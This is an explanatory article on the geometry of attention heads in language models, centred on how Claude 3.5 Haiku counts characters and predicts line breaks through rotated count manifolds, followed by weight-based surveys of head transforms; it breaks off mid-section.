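# Geometric transforms in the attention heads of language models, and how to test whether they are stable

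## How attention heads move and transform information

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which use components called attention heads to carry information from earlier places in the text to later ones. A head also changes this information by multiplying vectors by fixed matrices, which can rotate vectors, project them, stretch or shrink them, or reverse their sign. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have begun to describe single heads in these geometric terms. The main example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare two character counts by rotating one onto the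 other. Such a description could hold for one network on one kind of text, or for many networks, or it could reflect the tools more than the network.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, the list holds 50,257 tokens, according to the walk-through in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The model accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, assigns each one a vector of 768 numbers, and passes these vectors through 12 blocks of identical design. Each block has an attention layer, with several heads working in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

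Each token position has a vector that every layer adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" to the stream by adding its result. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers wrote at that position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model computes probabilities from them.

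Because the residual stream is additive, someone could rotate the entire stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. So no direction in the stream is meaningful on its own, and a claim like "this head rotates vectors by 30 degrees" is meaningful only relative to other vectors in the same model.

MLP layers work on one position at a time. They expand the vector, typically to four times the stream's width, apply a nonlinear function to each number and project the result back down. The nonlinear step means an MLP layer can't be reduced to a single matrix, which is a large part of why heads have been easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models without MLP layers and called this a major weakness, since these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (the numbers that training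 adjusts). Later work often replaces an MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the layer using interpretable features.

### One head, two parts

Take a head at position $i$ in the text, which can draw on its own position and all earlier ones, $j \leq i$. The head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score between two positions is the dot product of query and key:

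$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \leq i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to a score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7, so a modest difference in scores produces a large difference in weights. Most implementations divide the scores by a constant before converting them to weights. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern, and a head "attends" to a position when the weight there is large. The matrix product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which determines the scores, is the head's QK circuit.

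What the head writes is a weighted sum:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \leq i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

$W_V$ extracts a "value" from each source position, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. Their product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit. Each source position contributes the same vector to every destination, scaled by the attention weight. We can therefore study where a head reads and how it transforms what it reads separately, using different matrices. Elhage and colleagues extend this separation with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model once, record the attention patterns, and run it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. This makes the model much easier to analyze, but the analysis leaves out how the QK circuit produces the attention patterns.

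Real models normalise each stream vector before a head reads it, so the OV map acts on a rescaled copy. In many newer models, several heads share one value matrix, but each head has its own output matrix.

A head also acts on only a small part of the stream. In most of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream had 768 dimensions and each layer had 12 heads of 64 dimensions. The OV matrix of such a head is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions. The output therefore always lies in the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and the matrix maps at least 704 independent input directions to zero. In *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, Feng and Li (2026) write the map as $T = OV^{\top}$, where $O$ and $V$ each have one row per stream dimension and one column per head dimension. The head reads from the subspace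 spanned by the columns of $V$ and writes into the subspace spanned by the columns of $O$. A head that "rotates a representation" therefore rotates only the part that lies in the first subspace, and the result may lie in a different subspace.

### Rotation, projection, scaling and sign reversal

The four operations are easy to follow by hand in two dimensions. The table shows the results of applying each one to the vector (3, 1) once and then twice.

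| Transform | Rule for a vector (a, b) | (3, 1) becomes | Applied again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | (−b, a) | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |
| Projection onto the horizontal axis | (a, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Scaling by 2 | (2a, 2b) | (6, 2) | (12, 4) |
| Sign reversal | (−a, −b) | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) |

Rotation preserves all lengths and all angles between vectors, so it loses no information. Projection loses information. For example, (3, 1) and (3, 7) both become (3, 0), so the original vector can't be recovered from that output alone. Scaling changes how strongly a direction appears in the stream. Sign reversal can cancel what is already in the stream, because layers add their outputs to it and a head can write the negative of what is there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, though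 they offer deletion only as a possible function. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged, and a negative one also flips the vector.

The labels overlap. Two quarter-turns make a sign reversal, for example, as the first row of the table shows. Trained matrices also rarely fit one label exactly, so a geometric label is usually an approximate summary of what a map does to some chosen set of vectors. Elhage and colleagues ran into the limits of such summaries when they looked for copying heads, which raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. They used positive eigenvalues in the full path from input token to logit as the test for copying, and 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model met it. But a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of its input tokens, so they treat the result as strong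 evidence but not proof.

A transform in the OV circuit changes what a head writes, while a transform in the QK circuit changes which positions match. Rotation is especially useful in the QK circuit. Suppose a model places counts around a circle, 10 degrees per unit, so that 3 sits at 30 degrees and 5 at 50. The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so with no transform a query for 3 scores highest against a key for 3. If the QK matrix turns every key back by 20 degrees, the query for 3 scores highest against the key for 5 and the query for 4 against the key for 6, so one fixed matrix matches every count to the count two larger.

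This method cannot work for a count stored as a single number, because the matrix can then only multiply the product of the query and key by a constant. For example, a query of 3 with keys of 5 and 9 gives products of 15 and 27. A positive constant always gives the largest key the highest score and a negative one the smallest, so no constant can single out a key in between. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason a model that has to compare positions would represent them in more than one dimension. Haiku uses a version of the method to detect that a line of text is nearly full.

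### Features and manifolds

The circle of counts is a simple feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in the residual stream along which a continuous quantity varies. The older and more common unit of analysis is the feature, a direction in the stream whose activity tracks one property of the text. Researchers usually find features by sparse dictionary learning, in which they train a separate network to rebuild each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

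Gurnee and colleagues described the same object with both units, and neither description is more correct than the other. In a dictionary of 10 million features for Haiku, they found ten that respond to the number of characters in the current line. Each feature covers its own range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. They also averaged the stream vectors for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. The ten feature directions lie along this curve, and the strengths of the two or three active features locate points between them accurately enough to rebuild the curve with only mild kinks.

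Features and the curve are useful for different things. Dictionary learning finds features without a prior idea of what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first worked without it and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. But features break one mechanism into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler and shows a rotation directly, but researchers must already know which variable to plot. Gurnee and colleagues also used two other views of the same object, the six-dimensional subspace for interventions and 150 probes (classifiers that predict a count from the stream) to check what a head's matrices do to each count.

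A clean curve is evidence about a model's representation, but it doesn't by itself show what any attention head does, because a model could have the curve without a head that rotates it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), for example, fits probes to the internal vectors of openly available models to find where character position is easiest to recover, and describes that evidence as correlational.

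### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a recognisable part of the model's computation. The standard example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a head in the first layer writes information about the first "Ada" at the position of "Lovelace". A head in the second layer builds its keys from that information, so a query from the second "Ada" matches the position of "Lovelace". The second head's OV circuit then raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Someone who looked only at the second head's attention pattern would describe the behaviour correctly but miss the first head's role in producing it.

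Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the original model performs. An explanation can predict the output correctly and still be wrong about that computation, so researchers usually test it by intervening on the model. They either remove part of an activation (ablation) or replace an activation with one from another input (patching). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use attribution graphs to form hypotheses, then perturb the model to test them. Each graph maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

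### Four things that can change

Suppose researchers find a head that rotates one set of vectors onto another. The question of whether this finding is stable is vague until they specify what they will change to test it.

Researchers can test whether a transform is stable by changing the prompts and keeping everything else the same. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped their prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, which guards against relying on a pattern that appears in only one layout. A harder test also changes the task, for example from counting characters in a line to tracking the depth of nested brackets.

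Researchers can change the method of analysis while keeping the network and the text the same. For example, they can use a dictionary of a different size, freeze the attention patterns or leave them free, or replace an MLP layer with a transcoder. If a pattern disappears when the method changes, it may be an artifact of the method, since the network is the same.

Researchers can change the training seed, the random starting point of a training run, which changes the final weights while the architecture and data stay the same. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. Stream vectors from two runs can't be compared directly because each run ends up with its own arbitrary orientation. The study instead compares heads by their attention scores, which relate tokens to tokens and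 so can be compared across runs. This comparison covers the QK side of a head, so two heads could match and still transform what they read differently.

Researchers can also change the model family, a line of models with a shared design and training recipe, such as Pythia, Gemma or Qwen. The data, tokenizer, width and often the attention variant then change together, so it is hard to attribute a failure to any one of them. T-Tech studied the Haiku question in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar also varied the task, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma-2 models and one Qwen3 model. This design allows comparisons between models on the same task and between tasks in the same model.

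"Swapping the model" can refer to two of these changes. It can mean a change of method, in which part of a network is replaced with an interpretable substitute. For example, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and tested whether they recovered computations that researchers already understood. It can also mean a change of seed or family, in which a different trained network is used. A pattern missing from the substitute may still be present in the original network, since the substitute may have lost it. If the pattern is missing from a different trained network, the claim is less general but still holds for the first network.

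### The models

The models in this literature range from 70 million to 235 billion parameters. The smallest is the smallest Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues report that Michaud and colleagues had earlier identified line-break prediction as one of its 400 most prominent skills, which is evidence of the behaviour but not of what the heads do. The largest is Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of six models in which Feng and Li examined every head, 15,936 in total. Gemma 2 has 208 heads in its 2-billion-parameter version and 672 in its 9-billion-parameter version, based on the layer and head counts in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025).

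Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to classify by size. Gurnee and colleagues give no parameter count and call it "a large model", while Lindsey and colleagues call it Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Both descriptions are reasonable because they compare it with different models. It was the small, fast option in Anthropic's range, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its successor, Haiku 4.5, places that model in the company's "small, fast model class". But Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the toy transformers of 2021, and Anthropic offered it to businesses for work such as drafting sales emails. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* page, on its release in October 2024 it beat Opus 3, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks.

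Its weights were never public, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists its API retirement date as 19 February 2026. Outside researchers who want to inspect attention heads directly have to use other models.

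## How Claude 3.5 Haiku compares two counts by rotating one onto the other

Language models train on many texts with lines of limited width, such as source code, emails, scanned articles and court rulings. To predict such text well, a model has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They chose the task because the model is good at it and because a short program can produce any number of test passages with known answers. They traced the behaviour back to a rotation in the weights of particular attention heads.

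### Breaking lines at an unstated width

The running example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but that word and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. In a second version of the passage, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

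A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't encode length, and the passage doesn't give the line width. The model therefore has to compute the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word. The width is uncertain because a newline shows only that one word fitted and the next one didn't. In the aluminum passage, the two finished lines are 49 and 47 characters long. Together with the word that follows each line, these lengths narrow the width to between 49 and 52.

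To make test data, the team stripped the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a chosen width. Haiku adapted to every width they tried and predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Some errors are unavoidable because a model that counts perfectly can still mispredict the next word.

### A failed start

The team first tried to understand the mechanism with only probes and patching, partly to find out whether they needed dictionary features. They later gave three reasons why this went badly. They hadn't separated the current character count from the line width, so some of their probes targeted a mixture of the two. They didn't expect the model to represent the width only at newline tokens. And they began with linear probes for a single number, but the model's representation doesn't follow a straight line.

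An attribution graph of the aluminum passage gave the team a better start. It contained features for the width of the previous line, the position in the current line, the distance from the limit and the likely next word, all leading to features that raise the probability of a newline. But the graph wasn't enough either. The team saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines or wrapped text, and couldn't tell how they differed by reading the passages that activated them. When they plotted each feature's average activity against the character count in the synthetic data, the differences became clear and the ten count features stood out.

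Next they used QK attributions, which split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, to find which features drive attention. The strongest pair for the newline prediction was a key feature for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and a query feature for "the current character count is 35–50". Several such features were usually active at once with different strengths, which suggested that the features marked points along a continuous curve. Once the team had the curves, they could compute how a head's weight matrices transform them.

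### Adding up token lengths

The input doesn't contain character counts, so the first layers have to compute them. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count representation four times as much as MLP layers do. They analysed only the heads, so their account of counting leaves out the MLPs' smaller contribution.

They explain the principle with an imaginary single head. By default, this head puts all its attention on the previous newline and outputs zero. Each token after the newline takes a fixed share of the attention and adds a vector to the output. These vectors all point in the same direction, and each one's length is proportional to the number of characters in its token. If the share is 0.05 and the line so far has tokens of 4, 7 and 5 characters, the output has length 0.05 × (4 + 7 + 5) = 0.8. As the line grows, the output moves outward along a ray. At this share,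 the head has no attention left after 20 tokens, so it can't count longer lines by itself.

The real heads in layer 0, the model's first, work less neatly. Each one attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited stretch of recent tokens. The team walk through one of them, the head L0H1:

- For roughly the first four tokens it attends to the newline. The line must then be short, and the head's output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80.
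- Later, when none of its attention is on the newline, about eight tokens have gone by, at around five characters each including spaces. The output then points by default towards a count of 40.
- The OV circuit corrects this default. If the tokens it reads are shorter than four characters, the output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35, and if they have five characters or more it shifts the other way.
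- When the attention is split between the newline and other tokens, the output is a blend of these cases.

The correction is possible because the model's vectors for individual tokens already encode their lengths. The average vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly around a circle in two dimensions and oscillate along a third.

Each important head in layer 0 writes almost along a ray, much like the imaginary head. But the rays point in different directions, and the heads switch their attention from the newline to the text at different places in the line. Suppose one head's output moves east over the first 20 characters and a second head's output moves north over the next 20. Each output follows a straight line, but their sum moves east and then turns north. The sum of the outputs of Haiku's layer 0 heads curves in the same way.

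The outputs of five of these heads predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which means they account for 93% of its variation. With 11 heads from the first two layers, the $R^2$ is 0.97. The layer 1 heads read both the token lengths and the rough estimate from layer 0, and they write curves instead of rays, which makes the estimate more precise. The heads turn token lengths into the curve of counts only when their outputs are added together.

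### Why one dimension is not enough

The result is the twisting curve in six dimensions. The team also found that after layer 1, an ordinary linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but they warn against concluding from this that the model stores the count along a straight line. A linear probe can also predict the count accurately from a curve that winds around while drifting steadily in one direction.

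Counts represented along a straight line would be hard to match with a dot product and hard to tell from their neighbours. Neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, need some minimum distance between them to stand out from noise, so with 150 counts in a row, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Normalisation makes this worse because it leaves only a vector's direction to distinguish counts. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, so 150 counts on it would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

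A curve in more dimensions avoids both problems, and an invented example shows how. Give each count $n$ a position on three circles at once, one that takes 150 characters to go around, one that takes 75 and one that takes 50:

$$v(n)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{150},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{150},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{75},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{75},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{50},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{50}\right)$$

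Every $v(n)$ has length one, and the dot product of two of them depends only on the distance $d$ between the counts:

$$v(n)\cdot v(n+d)=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{150}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{75}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{50}\right)$$

The table compares this average of three cosines with the match that the largest circle would give alone.

| Distance between counts | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
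| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 53 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With one circle, a count 10 characters off target still matches at 0.91, so the comparison is imprecise. With three circles, the match at that distance is only 0.63, and neighbouring counts are about 5 degrees apart. However, the match no longer falls steadily with distance. It drops to −0.44 at 30 characters, rises to about zero at 53, and then falls again.

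### Ringing

Haiku's counts show the same rise and fall, which the team call "ringing" after a similar effect in signal processing. It appears in a plot of how each of their 150 count probes responds to tokens at every other count. Each probe's response falls off on both sides of its own count, then rebounds, leaving two faint bands on each side of the main one. The feature vectors and the averaged stream vectors have the same pattern.

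The researchers attribute the ringing to the model packing many counts into few dimensions. In 150 dimensions, every count could resemble its close neighbours and be at right angles to all the rest. The best five-dimensional approximation to that arrangement keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones, which produces the ringing. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

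So we should expect ringing whenever a network squeezes an ordered quantity into a small space, and it's weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The team drew these curves using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This method can also produce waves from data that merely change smoothly.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a later explanation based on the training text. How often two months or two years appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such statistics place the words on curves whose coordinates are sine waves, and that the fast waves produce the ripples. They also find matching curves in large language models. Their proof doesn't directly cover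 Haiku's curve, because a count of characters since the last newline isn't a word that appears near other words. But the mathematics is closely related, because in both cases similarity depends on the distance between two values, and sine waves are the natural coordinates for that kind of similarity.

To compare counts at an offset, there has to be a single matrix that slides the whole curve along itself. In the three-circle example, turning the circles by 12, 24 and 36 degrees moves every $v(n)$ exactly onto $v(n+5)$. Gurnee and colleagues point out that rippled curves in general have no such matrix, including the ones from their simulation, but that curves built from Fourier waves do. Haiku's curve is close to that kind. Fourier waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Part of the gap is there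 because Haiku's curve stretches out, with the features for larger counts covering wider ranges. A rotation is therefore a good approximation to what the heads do to the curve.

### The twist in the QK circuit

At each newline token, the model represents the width of the line that just ended, measured in characters since the previous newline. At every other token, it represents the count of characters so far in the current line. To find out how a head relates the two, the team trained a second set of 150 probes for the line width. They then took a head that the attribution graph had linked to the approaching end of a line, and multiplied the count probes by its query matrix $W_Q$ and the width probes by its key matrix $W_K$.

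In the residual stream, before any head acts on them, the probe for a count of $i$ is most similar to the probe for a width of $i$, but Gurnee and colleagues report a maximum cosine similarity of only about 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. After the boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the maximum is close to 1, and the probe for a count of $i$ best matches the probe for a width slightly larger than $i$. The team call this a twist of one curve relative to the other. As a control, they put the same probes through a random head in the same layer and found almost no structure. This control matters because mapping vectors into a smaller space can raise their similarity by accident.

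The rise from 0.25 to nearly 1 also shows that "rotation" describes only part of the transform, the offset. Counts and widths lie mostly in different directions of the residual stream, so the two matrices first have to pick out the relevant part of each and bring both into a shared space, which is closer to a projection.

As the current line grows, the query moves along the curve. Its match with the newline's key rises when the count is a little below the width, and the head then attends to the newline. The softmax makes attention peak much more sharply than the match does and suppresses the ringing. In the three-circle example, suppose the newline's score is ten times the match, and all other positions together weigh as much as one position with a score of 8. At a perfect match, the newline gets 88% of the attention. It gets about 16% ten characters from the target and 0.04% at the small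 rebound 53 characters away.

The matrix shifts every count by about the same amount, so one head works for any line width. The head also works for other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars, because the QK circuit handles the offset and the OV circuit separately copies information about which separator is used.

### Several heads with different offsets

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous because it depends mainly on how much the head attends to the newline. If that attention rises to a peak and then falls as the line end approaches, two different distances from the end give the same output. In the paper's example, a head would give the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17.

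Haiku has several boundary heads, which tend to come in sets of about three, at more than one layer. In one set, a head leaves the count and width curves aligned while the other two rotate them in opposite directions. The team trained probes for the number of characters remaining, up to 40, and tracked each head's output as the line filled up. In the set they describe in detail, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output lies close to a straight line, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced points, so every distance in the range has its own position.

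A head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't curve more than they do. The team say that after finding the first boundary head, they used this limit to predict, correctly, that there had to be others. This is fairly good evidence for the geometric account, because they made the prediction before looking for the other heads.

### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads act early, and features for the approaching limit appear about a third of the way through the model. These features don't depend on the next word. To decide whether the word fits, the model must compare the number of characters remaining, $i$, with the length of the likely next token, $j$. The word fits if $i-j$ is zero or more. In the aluminum passage, $i$ is 8 and $j$ is 9 including the space, so the word doesn't fit.

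About 90% of the way through the model, the average stream vectors for each value of $i$ and those for each value of $j$, from 1 to 15, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Different pairs of counts are therefore different points, and a plane can separate all the pairs that fit from all those that don't. If both counts lay along the same direction, 8 characters remaining with a 9-character token and 9 remaining with an 8-character token would both sum to 17, and nothing could separate them.

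When tested on real data, the plane derived from these averages had an AUC of 0.91 for predicting whether the next token should be a newline. This means that, given one position where a newline is due and one where it isn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the plane, and some occur because Haiku predicted a different word.

The features are consistent with this account. The most influential feature in the attribution graph is active when the next word would run past the limit. Its two largest inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the reverse when the next word barely fits.

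Haiku doesn't seem to have a more thorough mechanism that takes probability away from every word that is too long and gives it to the newline. At the ends of lines, its predictions differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines, and such a mechanism would not produce that difference.

### Removing and replacing the count

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading weights and averaging activity, which can't show that the model uses the curve. To test whether it does, the team ablated the subspace that holds the count, setting it to zero at one early layer, and measured how much worse Haiku predicted the next token. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. They note that this kind of test is risky in general, because a subspace found from one variable may also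 carry others, but they consider it more justified here because the count is active at nearly every token.

A finer test changed the count without removing it. At the end of the aluminum passage the true count is 42. The team subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average vector for some other count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, "also" and "called", keeping the count at "also" six characters behind the count at "called" so the two were consistent. Haiku's prediction of a newline changed as they varied $c$, even when they swapped only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace. They repeated both tests on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining and got similar results.

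These experiments show that Haiku uses the count to break lines. They are weaker evidence for the twist, because neither alters the query or key matrices of a boundary head. The evidence for the twist comes mainly from the weights, attention patterns that agree with them, and the successful prediction of further heads. A more direct test would be to change the offset in one head's matrices and check whether the line breaks move by the same number of characters.

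A subspace can also be necessary for a behaviour without containing everything the behaviour depends on. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a similar curve from Llama-3.1-8B made line-breaking much worse, but copying in a cleaner version from a fine-tuned model reduced the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

### Visual illusions

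The team's other test acts on attention directly. They searched a wider range of text for other things the counting heads do, and found that some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. Git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, use "@@" as a delimiter, so it makes sense to count from the "@@" there instead of from the newline.

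If those heads supply the count, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the lines. The heads split their attention between the newline and the "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the newline reliably. The team compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter, though they don't claim the causes are the same.

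Any odd insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. The model gave the newline a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. Most pairs changed this probability moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. Whether the two characters were the same or different made no clear difference. A small group of pairs, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction much more, and nearly all of these occur in code or as delimiters. Pairs that drew the counting heads further from their usual targets tended to disrupt the newline prediction more.

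The effect also appeared when the team asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and changing the order of the options didn't remove it.

The illusion is good evidence that the heads matter, because an observation about attention led to the discovery of a failure that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The evidence is still indirect, because a pair like "}}" may also make the passage look like code, which could change the prediction through other parts of the model. A correlation over 180 pairs doesn't separate the two effects. The illusion also concerns the heads that measure lines, so it doesn't show whether the boundary heads compare the measurements by rotation.

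### The complexity tax

As far as the team can tell, the features describe the computation accurately, but the description is complicated. If the line widths also had ten features, describing a single boundary head would take a hundred pairs of count and width features, each with its own strength. Describing the head as a rotation takes only two curves and one offset.

To check that the count features weren't an accident of the dictionary, they compared dictionaries of three different sizes. The features had very similar ranges in all three, including the gradual widening at larger counts, but the agreement wasn't complete. For example, three features cover counts of about 20 to 45. One is active at every line width, another mainly when lines are long, and the third mainly near the limit. The dictionary has split this part of the curve by a second variable.

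Avoiding the tax takes a lot of work, and for many mechanisms it may not be possible. The team had to know which variable to plot, and they describe their result as an existence proof more than a general recipe. They had only the features for the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as working out that the element with atomic number 13 is aluminum. They found that the row and column numbers of tables form similar rippled curves, but didn't trace the heads that use those curves.

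### What the study leaves unexplained

Even for line-breaking, the team list several questions they did not study. They don't know how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count or documents whose line width changes. The plane that separates words that fit from words that don't covers only a single next token, and they expect another mechanism for words made of several tokens and for cases where words of different lengths are about equally likely. They also leave open special cases such as footnote commands and web links, where some characters in the source don't appear on the page.

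The largest gap is that the team did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, which is one of the two numbers that the boundary heads compare. The model measures each finished line with a partly different set of heads from those that count the current one. It might then take the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. The aluminum passage can't show which, because its two earlier lines have 47 and 49 characters, and a line of 51 would be too long under either method.

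## Finding repeated transforms in the weights of attention heads

Gurnee and colleagues started from a behaviour, line-breaking, and traced it back to particular heads. Researchers can also start from the weights. They pick a property of a head's matrices, compute it for every head in a model, and count how often it appears. This takes no prompts and no guess about what each head is for, so one survey can cover thousands of heads. But the result only describes what a head would do to a vector, not which vectors reach the head or how strongly it attends to them, because those depend on the text.

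### The eigenvalue test for copying

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used positive eigenvalues to test whether heads copy. A positive eigenvalue in the map from input tokens to logits means that the tokens in some mixture, such as plural words, raise one another's logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are almost all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

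*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) condenses the test into one number, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their sizes:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The number is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 give 3/5, or 0.6. The paper applies this measure to a one-layer model with two heads that does indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "Ana and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with "Ana". One head's OV circuit copies. The other head's QK circuit has a value of −0.65, which the paper interprets as mostly suppressing attention.

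A small example shows how the test can mislead. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and the map from tokens to logits is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -4\\ 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it passes the test. But its first column shows that attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2. Elhage and colleagues also tried other definitions of copying, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These led to the same conclusion, but the researchers weren't sure that any of them was right. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves.

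The test worked best on induction heads. The team had selected these heads because they read strongly from an earlier head, a criterion that doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. All of them had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the QK and OV circuits, as the theory of induction requires.

### Applying a head's map twice

In September 2026, Feng and Li surveyed a different property of the OV map $T = OV^{\top}$. They applied the map twice and checked whether the result was a multiple of applying it once:

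$$T^2 \approx \alpha T$$

A transform $T$ is called scaled idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once and multiplying by a constant, so that $T^2 = \alpha T$. Projecting a vector onto an axis satisfies this with $\alpha = 1$, because the second projection changes nothing. Scaling by 2 satisfies it with $\alpha = 2$, and sign reversal with $\alpha = -1$. A quarter-turn doesn't satisfy it, because two quarter-turns make a sign reversal, which isn't a multiple of a quarter-turn.

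To measure how nearly a trained head has the property, they treat $T$ and $T^2$ as two long lists of numbers and take the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{P}(T)=\frac{\langle T^2,T\rangle^2}{\|T^2\|^2\,\|T\|^2}$$

Here $\langle T^2,T\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the overall size of $T$. Because of the square, it doesn't depend on the sign of $\alpha$ either.

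Writing out the second application shows what a score of 1 requires:

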